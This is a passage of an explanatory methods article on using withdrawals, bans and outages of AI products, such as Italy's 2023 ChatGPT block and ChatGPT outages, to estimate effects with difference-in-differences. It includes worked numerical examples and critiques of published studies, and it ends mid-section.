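# Using AI product withdrawals to measure real-world effects with difference-in-differences

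## What the method compares and what it assumes

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating an event's effect without an experiment. It measures how an outcome changed in a group the event reached and in a group it did not, then subtracts the second change from the first. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s. It also cites a count showing that almost a quarter of the empirical working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research mentioned the method in 2018.

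Governments and companies have repeatedly withdrawn AI products, which gives the method many cases to study. When a regulator bans a chatbot or a developer retires a model, some people lose a tool that others keep. Here, a withdrawal means any change that takes a deployed AI model, feature or level of access away from people who had it, temporarily or permanently. The people who lose the product form the treated group, and the loss is the "treatment". The comparison group's outcomes stand in for what would have happened to the treated group without the loss.

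### Why not compare users with non-users?

Comparing people who use a product with people who do not, or heavy users with light ones, is simpler but can mislead, because people choose whether and how much to use it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with artificial characters, and related their wellbeing to how they used it. If the heaviest users in such a survey were the least happy, the chatbots might have made them unhappy, or unhappy people might have sought out chatbots. Statistical controls help only with the differences that the survey recorded.

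Following the same people over time does not fully solve this problem. A programmer may start using an AI assistant the same week a big project begins, when their output would have risen anyway. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argue for studying the loss of a tool instead of its adoption, because adopters differ from others in skill, motivation and the demands of their projects, and they adopt at different dates. When OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the authorities there objected on privacy grounds, keen and indifferent users lost it on the same day.

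Groups are usually better defined by access than by use. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) studied an AI writing tool that the petition site Change.org launched in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before launching it in Australia. They knew which countries had the tool but could not reliably tell who used it, so they compared countries. Their estimate therefore averages over petition writers who used the tool and those who ignored it. They estimated that over half of the petitions were written with the tool.

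A loss of access imposed from outside is still not random. If the reasons for imposing it are related to how the outcome would have changed anyway, the comparison can again be biased.

### Four numbers

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two regions, North and South, have the same AI image-editing tool. North's regulator orders it switched off, and South keeps it. The outcome is weekly reports of abusive edited images per million residents.

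| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (loses the tool) | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| South (keeps the tool) | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| North minus South | 10 | −6 | −16 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is North's change minus South's change, or −12 − 4 = −16. Comparing the regions using only the "after" column gives −6, which assumes that they had the same underlying rate of abuse. The "before" column shows that they did not. North's change alone gives −12, but South's rise suggests that something else changed in the meantime.

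To see what the −16 refers to, think of each region as having two possible figures for the later period, one with the tool gone and one with the tool still there. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Only one of the two ever happens. North lost the tool, so its 38 is on record, and the figure it would have reached with the tool still running is not on record anywhere. The effect of the withdrawal on North is 38 minus that missing figure. The average of this difference over everyone who lost the product is the effect on the treated:

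effect on the treated = average of [outcome without the product − outcome with it], among those who lost it, after the withdrawal

Difference-in-differences estimates the missing figure by adding South's change to North's starting point, 50 + 4 = 54. Subtracting that estimate from North's actual figure again gives 38 − 54 = −16. This is probably the more useful way to read a published estimate, because it shows the assumption that North would have had 54 reports a week, and readers can judge whether that is believable.

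The estimate of −16 applies to North. A withdrawal in South could have a larger or smaller effect, since users there may be more or less careful. An average effect also depends on whether places or people count equally, and the choice can matter a good deal. Baker and colleagues estimate how the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, affected adult deaths in 2014. Their estimate for the average county, with every county counted equally, is 0.1 more deaths per 100,000. For the average adult, with counties weighted by adult population, it is 2.6 fewer. If North is one large city and forty rural districts, the analyst should choose which average to use before looking at the results.

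### The same estimate as a regression

Real studies follow thousands of users or districts over many weeks, and researchers usually obtain the estimate from a regression with a fixed effect for each unit and each period:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × Lost(i,t) + e(i,t)

Y(i,t) is the outcome for unit i in week t. The constant a(i) absorbs whatever makes that unit permanently high or low, and b(t) absorbs whatever moves every unit in the same week, such as a shared holiday. Lost(i,t) equals 1 in the weeks after unit i loses the product and 0 otherwise. β is the estimate, and the last term is what remains unexplained. In the example, North's constant is 10 higher than South's and the later period adds 4, so without β the equation would put North at 40 + 10 + 4 = 54 in the later period. β = −16 brings that down to the observed 38. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna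 and colleagues, 2022) shows that with two periods and the same units in both, β equals the four-number estimate exactly. The regression also supplies a standard error.

The match no longer holds when groups lose the product at different dates. Part of β then comes from comparing a group that has just lost the product with one that lost it earlier. If the earlier group's outcome is still changing, that group is a poor substitute for people who kept the product. In theory, β can be negative even when every true effect is positive. Newer estimators avoid this by using only units that still have the product as the comparison group.

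The practical importance of this problem is less clear than the theory suggested. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) re-ran 1,430 of these staggered regressions from 116 economics papers. The sign changed in 12.0 to 14.9 per cent of the comparisons with two newer estimators, partly because of noise. Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4 per cent. Standard errors were 40 per cent larger on average with one of the newer estimators, but only 9 per cent larger with the other, which predicts each missing outcome from the untreated observations. Since the second estimator loses so little precision, there is little reason to use the older regression and risk getting the wrong sign.

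### Ratios

Analysts can also compare two changes by dividing one by the other. Reports in North fell to 38/50 = 0.76 of their earlier level, while in South they rose to 44/40 = 1.10. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.76 / 1.10 = 0.69, or about 31 per cent fewer reports than expected. Analysts of counts often prefer this ratio because four extra reports are a larger proportional change in a place that had 40 than in one that had 400. They usually estimate it with a Poisson regression, in which effects multiply instead of adding. Bonabi and colleagues did so with fixed effects for each user and each week, comparing developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy with those in France and Portugal. Their ratio for coding output during the ban was 0.936, a fall of 6.4 per cent.

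The −16 and the 0.69 rest on different assumptions. The subtraction assumes that, without the withdrawal, North would have gained 4 reports as South did, reaching 54. The ratio assumes that North would have grown by 10 per cent as South did, reaching 55. The two figures are close because the regions started at similar levels. If South had gone from 5 to 9 instead, the subtraction would still give 54, but the ratio would give 90. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the choice of scale is harmless in essentially three situations: the groups are as good as randomly assigned, the outcome's distribution would not have changed over time without the withdrawal, or the population is a mixture of those two cases. Regions that a regulator singled out will seldom fit any of these, so researchers should explain why they chose their scale.

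When data contain zeros, researchers often add one to each value, take logarithms and read the result as a percentage. This is best avoided because the result depends on the units. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) re-examines a study of bribes to customs officers after a tariff cut between Mozambique and South Africa. The estimate is −3.7 with the bribes in Mozambican currency and −0.11 with the same bribes in thousands of US dollars. The Poisson regression gives a fall of 82 per cent. Counts of abusive images by district present the same problem when many districts report none in a given week.

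### What an event study plots

An event study is a version of the method that estimates a separate difference for each period before and after the withdrawal, so it shows the timing of an effect, which a single estimate can't show. The analyst picks a base week, normally the last one before the withdrawal, and plots how much the gap between the groups in every other week differs from the gap in that week. If North was 10 above South in the base week and is 6 below it in a later week, the point for the later week is −16. Points before the withdrawal should be close to zero if the groups were moving together, though flat points there are weaker evidence of this than they look.

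Bonabi and colleagues report their weekly results as ratios, so a value of 1 means no effect. The ratios for the four weeks of the Italian ban are 0.921, 0.971, 0.993 and 0.926. Output fell, nearly recovered by the third week and fell again, but only the first week's result is significant at the 5 per cent level. The four ratios average about 0.95, whereas the regression that gives a single estimate for the whole ban puts it at 0.936, a fall of 6.4 per cent. That regression compares the ban with all eight weeks before it, which were on average nearly 2 per cent above the base week used for the weekly ratios, so the choice of baseline accounts for more than one percentage point of the 6.4 per cent. Baker and colleagues find the same kind of gap in their Medicaid data over several years, where the estimate is −0.70 deaths per 100,000 with one baseline and −2.53 with the other.

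Corpus and colleagues plot a launch rather than a withdrawal, but the plot is read the same way. In the weeks after the full launch, the median petition in the countries with the tool was 50 to 70 words longer, relative to the base week, than the Australian trend implied. They excluded the 26-week trial period from the estimate because they could not know which users had the tool. When a company withdraws a product gradually, the weeks of partial access call for the same caution.

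### Three assumptions

Calculating the effect from four recorded averages, without observing the 54, takes three assumptions, each of which justifies one substitution. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) works through the algebra. The effect on North equals its actual change minus the change it would have had with the tool still running. Under parallel trends, South's change can replace that second, unseen change. Under no anticipation, North's recorded 50 can be used as a starting point unaffected by the coming withdrawal. Under no spillover, South's recorded figures can be treated as unaffected by anything that happened in North.

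Parallel trends means that, without the withdrawal, average outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount, though their levels may differ. As Roth and colleagues explain, the treated group may even have been selected because its level is permanently high, since subtraction removes permanent differences. Selecting a group because of where its outcome is heading creates a difference that subtraction does not remove. In the example, the assumption fails if North's regulator acted on a chance spike in reports that would have subsided anyway. If North would have fallen to 45 without the withdrawal, the true effect would be −7, and the other 9 of the 16 would come from the spike fading.

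No anticipation means that the withdrawal changed nothing before it took effect. This assumption fails if North's users heard about the ban two weeks ahead and rushed to make images, pushing the "before" figure up to 50. If the normal figure was 46, the correct estimate is −12. Baker and colleagues treat an announcement that changes behaviour as the true start of the treatment, so the "before" weeks should end when the news breaks. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) adds that researchers who worry about anticipation are generally thinking of the decision to withdraw the product, not the loss itself, and the two can have different effects. Researchers should state which effect they want to measure. Users in South, the comparison group, may also act in anticipation if they wrongly expect the ban to reach them next. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity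 to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) has to rule this out explicitly.

The no-spillover assumption is that the withdrawal in North did not affect outcomes in South. This assumption fails if abusers in North switch to accounts in South and target people who live there, which would inflate South's figure of 44 and make the withdrawal look more effective than it was. Developers and competitors can also affect outcomes in South by reacting to the withdrawal.

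### The effect of losing, not of the tool alone

If all three assumptions hold, the estimate of −16 measures the net effect of the withdrawal, which can be smaller than the number of reports the tool was generating because some users switch to other tools. Suppose the tool was behind 30 of the 54 weekly reports that North would otherwise have had. After the withdrawal, some of its users move to a rival editor and produce images that lead to 14 reports a week. The total falls by 16, from 54 to 38, whereas a count of reports traced to the tool would have given 30. The net effect is what a regulator needs when deciding whether to order a withdrawal, but an engineer judging the tool's safeguards needs the count of 30, which difference-in-differences cannot estimate without separate data on where users went.

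The estimate therefore depends on which alternatives were available at the time. Bonabi and colleagues point out that Google's chatbot Bard reached Europe only in July 2023, after the Italian ban had ended. Developers would have many more alternatives during the same ban today, so the measured loss would probably be smaller.

Bonabi and colleagues present their 6.4 per cent drop as a 6.4 per cent increase from having access. The increase should be slightly larger, at 6.8 per cent, because it is measured from 0.936 back up to 1. A more important problem is the assumption that taking ChatGPT from people who were used to it shows how much they gained from it in the first place. Someone who has built a routine around a tool and loses it overnight may do worse, for some weeks, than someone who never had it.

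## Choosing a withdrawal that can serve as an experiment

How much an analyst can learn from a withdrawal depends largely on how it happened. The analyst can find out most of that before collecting any outcome data by asking seven questions. Did access end on a sharp date? Was the withdrawal a surprise? Was the reason for it unrelated to the outcome? Did comparable people keep access? Did the loss last long enough? Did anything else launch that day? Had people used the product long enough for losing it to matter?

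### What makes an event usable

The treatment starts when people lose the product, which may differ from the date on the order. Italy's ChatGPT block is unusually easy to date. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, date the decision to 30 March 2023. DW's *ChatGPT* (2023) covered the announcement on Friday 31 March, and Reuters reported that OpenAI took the service offline that same day. Character.AI's exclusion of minors is harder to date. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the company announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Users may lose access on different days under such a deadline, and only account records show when each user did. Without those records, it is safer to drop the weeks between the announcement and the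 deadline from the analysis.

Those weeks also gave teenagers on Character.AI time to say goodbye to a character or try another app, and either could change their mood before the ban began. Italian users had almost no warning of the ChatGPT block, which was the first in a Western country, but they could anticipate its end. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a notice the Italian data protection authority issued on 12 April, listed what OpenAI had to do by 30 April to get the service back. From then on, a user could reasonably put off a task for two weeks. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to Fortune (2023). The first twelve days of the block are therefore less affected by anticipation than the rest.

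Whether the reason for a withdrawal is unrelated to the outcome depends on which outcome the study measures. The Italian authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data and did not check users' ages. Neither objection has much to do with how much code Italian programmers write, but the lack of age checks is related to harm to children, so a study of that outcome would be less convincing. Character.AI acted under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, so teenagers' distress is both part of the reason for the withdrawal and the outcome most researchers would want to measure.

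The most useful comparison group is usually the people who fall just outside the rule. For a national ban, these are users across the border. For a minimum age of 18, they are 18-year-olds, who can be compared with 17-year-olds on the same service. But some 17-year-olds may keep access by giving a false date of birth, and including them in the treated group makes the measured effect smaller than the true effect of losing access.

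The loss of access also has to last longer than the outcome takes to respond. Four weeks without ChatGPT is long enough for an effect to appear in weekly coding output, but too short for one to appear in hiring or exam results. In the invented example, North's victims may take weeks to discover and report an edited image, so most reports in the first two weeks after the switch-off would be about images made before it.

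A launch on the same day as a withdrawal changes what the estimate measures. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 as it released GPT-5, so a before-and-after comparison measures the effect of replacing one model with the other. Launches close to the withdrawal date can also distort the estimate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, about two weeks before the Italian block, in both Italy and the comparison countries. Subtracting the change in the comparison countries removes the effect of that launch if people in Italy and elsewhere took up GPT-4 at a similar rate.

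Some products disappear before users come to depend on them. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool that Meta withdrew after a week. A researcher could learn almost nothing about sustained use from their removal. ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy blocked it, long enough for early adopters to form habits but probably not for many firms to reorganise their work around it.

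Lists of past events make the search easier, but they have biases. Do and colleagues compiled 30 disruptions on 19 AI companion platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, recording each one's announcement, effective date and any later reversal. They started from 79 apps with at least a million downloads and searched the news for words such as "retire" and "ban". They included an event only if it provoked a documented negative reaction or users lost the companion altogether. That rule suits a study of how disruptions do harm, but averaging over the list would overstate the distress caused by a typical model change, because the list omits changes that nobody minded.

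### Six events against the seven questions

A question mark in the table means that the analyst still has to settle the point from the developer's notices before using the event.

| Event | Sharp date | Surprise | Reason unrelated to outcome | Comparable people kept access | Duration | Other launch that day | Prior use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 31 March 2023 | Yes | Yes | For work, yes; for harm to minors, no | Yes, in other countries | Four weeks | None known | Four months |
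| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Yes | Largely | Probably | Not within ChatGPT | Days, for paying users | GPT-5 | Over a year |
| Character.AI under-18s, November 2025 | No | No, announced in October | For teenagers' wellbeing, no | Yes, adults | Open-ended | ? | Years, for some |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | ? | Less than the first time | ? | ? | ? | ? | Nearly two years |
| Closure of Sora, 2026 | ? | ? | ? | No, once every channel closed | Permanent | ? | Over a year |
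| Claude Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? | Temporary | ? | ? |

For a study of work, Italy is the strongest candidate. The Character.AI withdrawal offers a good comparison group, but its timing and the reason for it are weaknesses, so it is better suited to studying outcomes that did not prompt the decision, such as time spent on other apps. The two GPT-4o removals affected different groups of users. By the second removal, in February 2026, users had already lost the model once, and some of the most attached may have left or prepared a replacement. People still using it in January were therefore a selected group, and an estimate for them would not apply to people who were using it in August 2025.

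With a product like Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the company can close the app and the developer interface on different dates, and customers who still have access can serve as a comparison group in the meantime. Researchers need a timeline by hour, country and account type before they can judge the temporary suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an experiment. Temporary suspensions, such as this one and ChatGPT's in Italy, help rule out other causes. If an outcome falls when access ends and recovers when access returns, few other explanations fit both changes. But the product should return unchanged. Italians had to pass an age gate to use ChatGPT again, so some of the youngest users may not have come back.

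### When everyone loses the product at once

A developer that retires a model usually retires it for everyone, which leaves no unaffected group like South for comparison. Researchers can still compare people who had relied on the product heavily with people who had hardly used it. The economist David Card used a similar approach to study a rise in the US federal minimum wage, which applied in every state. He compared states by the share of teenagers who had been earning less than the new minimum, since the rise would have more effect where that share was higher (cited in Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021, *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*). *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) similarly compares share prices within Italy during the ban, between firms more and less exposed to the technology.

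The regression replaces the yes-or-no variable for losing the product with a measure of how much each unit had to lose:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × Exposure(i) × After(t) + e(i,t)

Exposure(i) is exposure intensity, meaning how heavily unit i used the product before the withdrawal. After(t) equals 1 for everyone once the product is gone. The constants a(i) and b(t) serve the same purpose as before. β is the additional change in the outcome for each one-point increase in exposure intensity.

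Suppose the developer had withdrawn the image tool in South on the same day too. The analyst could no longer use South's rise of 4 as a comparison and would have to compare districts within North. Half of North's population lives in districts where people made 14 edits a week per 100 residents, and half in districts where they made 2. Weekly reports per million fall from 64 to 40 in the heavy-use districts and stay at 36 in the light-use ones, which averages out to North's overall fall from 50 to 38.

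Reports changed by −24 in the heavy districts and by 0 in the light ones, a difference of −24 for a gap of 12 edits, so β = −2. Multiplying β by North's average of 8 edits gives −16, the same answer as the comparison with South. This last step assumes that the effect is proportional to use all the way down to zero, which these data can't establish. If it is, the withdrawal cut reports by 28 in the heavy districts and by 4 in the light ones, where an upward drift of 4 offset the fall. But effects of −34 and −10, with an upward drift of 10, would produce the same figures. Without a group that kept the tool or never used it, the comparison gives only the difference between the two effects.

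It is better to measure exposure by averaging each person's use over several months, ending before news of the withdrawal broke. If the analyst counts people as heavy users based on the last week before the withdrawal, the group will include some who were having an unusually busy week and would have cut back anyway. It may also include people who rushed to use the product before it disappeared.

### A stronger parallel-trends assumption

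Comparing heavy with light users requires more than ordinary parallel trends, because both groups lost the product. Callaway and colleagues call the extra requirement strong parallel trends. For the image tool, it means that if all of North's districts had lost just 2 weekly edits per 100 residents, their reports would have changed, on average, as they did in the districts that really lost 2. The same must hold for a loss of 14. How much people used the tool must therefore be unrelated to how they would respond to losing a given amount of it.

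That condition is hard to meet, since people tend to use a tool heavily because they get more out of it. Suppose users in the heavy districts were also more inclined to make abusive images, so that losing only 2 edits per 100 residents would have cut reports there by 10 instead of 4. Their actual loss of 14 edits cut reports by 28, so the additional 12 edits account for 18 of that. The other 6 reports in the 24-report gap between the groups come from differences between the users, which Callaway and colleagues call selection bias. The regression therefore gives 2 reports per edit, while the true response in the heavy districts is 1.5, even though ordinary parallel trends holds.

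No check on the weeks before the withdrawal can detect the problem. Data from those weeks show how the groups' outcomes change while everyone has the tool, but not how the groups would respond to losing the same amount of it. Callaway and colleagues report that researchers commonly state the ordinary assumption but interpret their results as if they had made the stronger one. They do not recommend routinely making the stronger assumption, which they consider implausible in many applications.

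A second difficulty is that β reduces a whole curve of responses to one number. When responses differ across levels of exposure, the regression gives most weight to those near the average exposure, regardless of how many people have that exposure. Callaway and colleagues re-examined a 1983 reform of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The reform ended a subsidy for hospitals' labour costs, and hospitals with more Medicare patients lost more. Callaway and colleagues estimated that it raised the ratio of capital to labour by about 18 per cent, 1.5 times the comparable regression estimate. Leaving out the hospitals with no Medicare patients shrank β by 78 per cent, although it did not change how any of the remaining hospitals had responded.

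The simplest remedy is to sort users into several bands of prior use and estimate a separate change for each. If some people never used the product, comparing all users with them gives the average effect on users and requires only the ordinary assumption, not the stronger one. But non-users may differ too much from users for this comparison to work. In the Medicare case, about 15 per cent of hospitals lost nothing, and they tended to treat children or psychiatric patients. A study of programmers would have the same problem if the only people who had never opened an AI assistant were close to retirement. It is probably best to report this comparison alongside the one between heavy and light users, since a result that appears only in the second depends on the assumption that is harder to defend.

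### Outages as very short withdrawals

Products can also become unavailable by accident, through outages. Outages are sudden and unannounced, and they happen repeatedly, which official bans rarely do. Their weakness is that all users lose the service at the same time. Finance researchers have used outages the most, because stock markets record behaviour minute by minute.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied ChatGPT outages during US trading hours and found that trading volume fell significantly. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, the team found eight major outages between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, and searched the news to make sure no other service had failed at the same times. Chong puts the fall in volume at roughly 10 per cent of its average level. This is a very large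 effect for a product less than a year old, and with only eight events, a few afternoons of unusually light trading could account for part of it.

Two further patterns make coincidence less likely. The marked decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which fits investors using ChatGPT to digest information before trading better than it fits a fault in the trading system. The decline was also larger for firms that released news just before or during the outage, which is close to a comparison of heavy with light exposure. Losing ChatGPT should matter most for firms with fresh news, whereas a quiet afternoon would affect all stocks. Cheng and colleagues also found a stronger effect for firms with more shares held by institutions that trade frequently.

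*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines retail investors (small private investors) over a longer period. It covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted from 16 to 390 minutes and totalled about 35 hours. For each stock, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same clock time on the previous five trading days. Retail trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower during outages, and the number of retail trades was 6.3 per cent lower.

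The matching removes differences between stocks and the daily rhythm of trading, but not other reasons the day of the outage might have been quieter than the days before. On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 New York time and stayed down past the close of trading. The comparison days were 13 to 17 March, excluding the 15th because of another outage. Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed on 10 March, so trading that week was probably heavier than normal, and ordinary trading on Monday the 20th could look like a drop.

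Several of the study's checks are relevant to this worry. The estimate for volume hardly changed when He excluded firms with news, days with major economic announcements, outages shorter than half an hour, or outages that began before 10 in the morning. OpenAI's incident reports gave a cause for 11 of the 21 outages, such as database faults and power failures, and none of these causes had a plausible link to the stock market.

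The placebo test is less reassuring than it sounds. It repeats the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier, when ChatGPT was working, so the estimated effect should be close to zero. The estimates were not statistically significant, with t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for the number of trades, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. But if the standard errors were similar in both tests, the estimated drops in trading for the placebo dates were more than half as large as those for the real outages. Some of the 5.6 per cent fall may therefore reflect trading that was already slowing down.

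A true difference-in-differences would add a second subtraction. An analyst could take the change from the morning to the outage window on the outage day, then subtract the change between the same hours on earlier days. This would remove anything that made the whole day quiet. An analyst could also compare providers. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2021) contrasted outages at Robinhood, a broker popular with inexperienced investors, with outages at traditional retail brokers. A researcher tried to repeat the ChatGPT analysis with competing AI tools but could not find complete public records of their outages.

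### What minutes or hours can show

When an outcome changes during an outage, that is good evidence that people were relying on the tool at that moment for something that could not wait. The evidence is stronger when the outcome is specific. Many things can reduce trading volume, but WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a more specific measure, how closely retail trades matched AI-generated sentiment about companies. The match appeared soon after ChatGPT's release and fell away during outages. It is hard to think of a reason for that pattern other than lost access.

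Outages are much weaker evidence about lasting effects. An investor who can't reach ChatGPT at two o'clock may place the same trade at four, in which case the outage only delayed the trade. Researchers can check for this by measuring whether trading rebounds after service returns. A short outage may appear more harmful per hour than a permanent withdrawal because users don't have time to retrain, rewrite workflows or switch suppliers. It may also appear less harmful, since people who expect the service back by evening have no reason to grieve for a companion or give up a project.

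He argues that the estimates are a lower bound because some investors presumably switched to other AI tools. That is reasonable for the effect of losing all such tools at once, but switching is part of the net effect of losing ChatGPT alone.

A change in behaviour also doesn't show whether the tool was doing good. Both outage studies found that trades moved prices less while ChatGPT was down. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that well-informed trading had declined, and they also link AI-assisted trading to share prices that are more informative in the long run. The other study interprets the fall as a recovery from herding, in which investors using the same chatbot overreact together. It found that volatility fell by about 9 per cent during outages, with the largest proportional fall in the part common to the whole market. The two studies cover different investors and periods,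 so both explanations could be partly right, but the outages alone aren't enough to choose between them.

Short outages can't measure effects on outcomes that change slowly. If North's image tool failed for 40 minutes, the number of edits in those minutes would collapse, but the weekly count of abuse reports would barely change. Investment returns are also slow to change. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds relying more on AI earned higher returns, and it uses ChatGPT outages to support the claim that AI caused the difference. Returns build up over months, so an outage of a few hours can test only a small part of that claim.

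Outages can still help with a later, longer withdrawal by showing who depended on the product. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in the working-paper version of their study, used each firm's change in trading volume during outages to measure how much AI-assisted trading its shares attracted. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses outages to measure firms' exposure to ChatGPT. In North, an analyst without usage logs could see where uploads of edited images dropped most during the tool's past failures and treat those districts as the heavy users. A few outages would give a noisy ranking, and random errors in measured exposure generally bias the estimate of β towards zero, so a small estimate would be weak evidence that the tool did little.

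## The Italian ChatGPT ban: one event, four studies

Studies of Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT in spring 2023 have produced conflicting results. Three papers use public records of coding on GitHub, and their headline estimates range from a 50 per cent fall in output to a small rise among less experienced developers. A fourth uses share prices and estimates a loss of about 9 per cent for the firms most exposed to the technology.

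### What happened

Bertomeu and colleagues recount that OpenAI paused ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 after finding a flaw that exposed some users' chat histories and personal details to others. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority issued an order that gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had changed and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide sales. Within days of the cut-off on 31 March, the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained that young people, companies and start-ups had been using ChatGPT for work.

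By 6 April OpenAI was offering remedies, and people widely expected the service to return, though nobody had set a date. Regulators in France, Spain and Germany announced investigations on 11, 13 and 24 April, so users in those countries had some reason to fear losing access too. When ChatGPT returned on 28 April, its new age check excluded children under 13, and people could object to OpenAI training its models on their data.

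Kreitmeir and Raschky published the earliest results, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), on 20 April, while the ban was still in force. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more users and reaches a different conclusion. Bonabi and colleagues followed developers for much longer, and Bertomeu and colleagues studied listed companies.

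| Study | Who | Period | Outcome | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 1,786 GitHub users in Italy; 6,407 in Austria and France | 27–28 March against 3–4 April | Publishing a software release on a given day | About −50%, among users who list an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 27–30 March against 3–6 April | Any coding output on a given day | No clear effect overall; about +8% for newer accounts |
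| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 21,151 GitHub users in Italy; 66,871 in France and Portugal | Eight weeks before the ban, four during, four after | Weekly count of coding actions | −6.4% during the ban |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | 228 Italian listed firms; 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe | 31 March to 28 April | Share-price return | −8.7% for firms in exposed industries |

### The first days on GitHub

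The 50 per cent figure covers only releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can download. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4 per cent published a release on an average day. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the ban cut this share by 1.2 percentage points, or half, on its first Monday and Tuesday. Over the next three working days, the estimated fall was only 0.3 points and not statistically significant. They suggest that developers lost time looking for ways around the block and then caught up.

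This is weak evidence for a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 10 per cent to one of roughly 90 per cent. The broader measures of coding activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four outcomes in two groups of users for those two days, and only one of the eight results was significant at the 5 per cent level. If the ban had done nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three.

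They also conclude that users with 15 followers or fewer drove much of the fall, but the estimate is −1.1 points both for those users and for users with more followers. Only the standard errors differ, which is not evidence that the ban affected the two groups differently.

For the 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a broader outcome, whether a user saved a change to code (a "commit"), closed a request to merge a change into a project (a "pull request"), closed a reported problem (an "issue") or published a release on a given day. Users did at least one of these on about 23 per cent of days. The estimated effect of the ban was +0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true effect could easily be zero.

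They then split users by the age of their accounts. For those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, output rose by 1.9 points, or about 8 per cent. This is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the p-value rises to 0.18 once they correct for the number of tests. These users also had a higher "merge ratio", meant to capture the share of their pull requests that project owners accepted, and this result survives the correction. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat the ratio as a measure of quality, but its average, 0.026, is almost the same as the share of days on which these users had any pull request accepted, 0.027. The ratio therefore seems to capture mostly how often people got code accepted, not how good the code was.

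There are other reasons to doubt that losing ChatGPT made newer users more productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for the same working days before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, and estimated a rise of 1.6 points for newer Italian accounts. The 2022 sample was smaller and the result was not significant, but it is close enough to the 2023 estimate of 1.9 that the 2023 rise may partly reflect how Italians usually work before Easter. The last day of the study was also the Thursday before Easter, a public holiday in most of Spain, which is one of the comparison countries. That would make Italy look busier. Kreitmeir and Raschky report, though, that leaving out any one comparison country makes little difference.

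The time between newer users' first and last actions of the day also grew by about eight minutes, from an average of 51 minutes. This may only reflect that they were active on more days, but it fits poorly with the claim that working time did not change.

The main results include one loss. The share of days on which users closed an issue fell by 0.45 points from an average of 1.4, or about a third. But this result depends on allowing Italy and the comparison countries to follow separate straight-line trends, which Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate from four working days on each side of the ban. Without those trends, the fall shrinks to 0.05 points, while the rise in overall output nearly doubles to 1.2 points and becomes significant. With so few days, it is hard to say which version is right.

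### Sixteen weeks of coding

Bonabi and colleagues collected weekly data from 4 February to 26 May 2023. They measured productivity by adding up new projects, commits and pull requests. In Italy, commits made up 5.3 of the average 5.9 actions a week. "Knowledge sharing" is the number of pull requests reviewed, issues opened and discussions joined, and "skill acquisition" is the number of programming languages someone uses in a project for the first time.

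To make the groups more alike, they matched Italian users to French and Portuguese users with similar profiles and past activity. The productivity regression uses 298,632 user-weeks, equivalent to about 18,700 people over the full 16 weeks. That is far fewer than the 88,022 users in the abstract, partly because this kind of regression can't use anyone whose count is zero every week.

Their model is a Poisson regression with one term for the ban and another for the weeks after OpenAI restored access:

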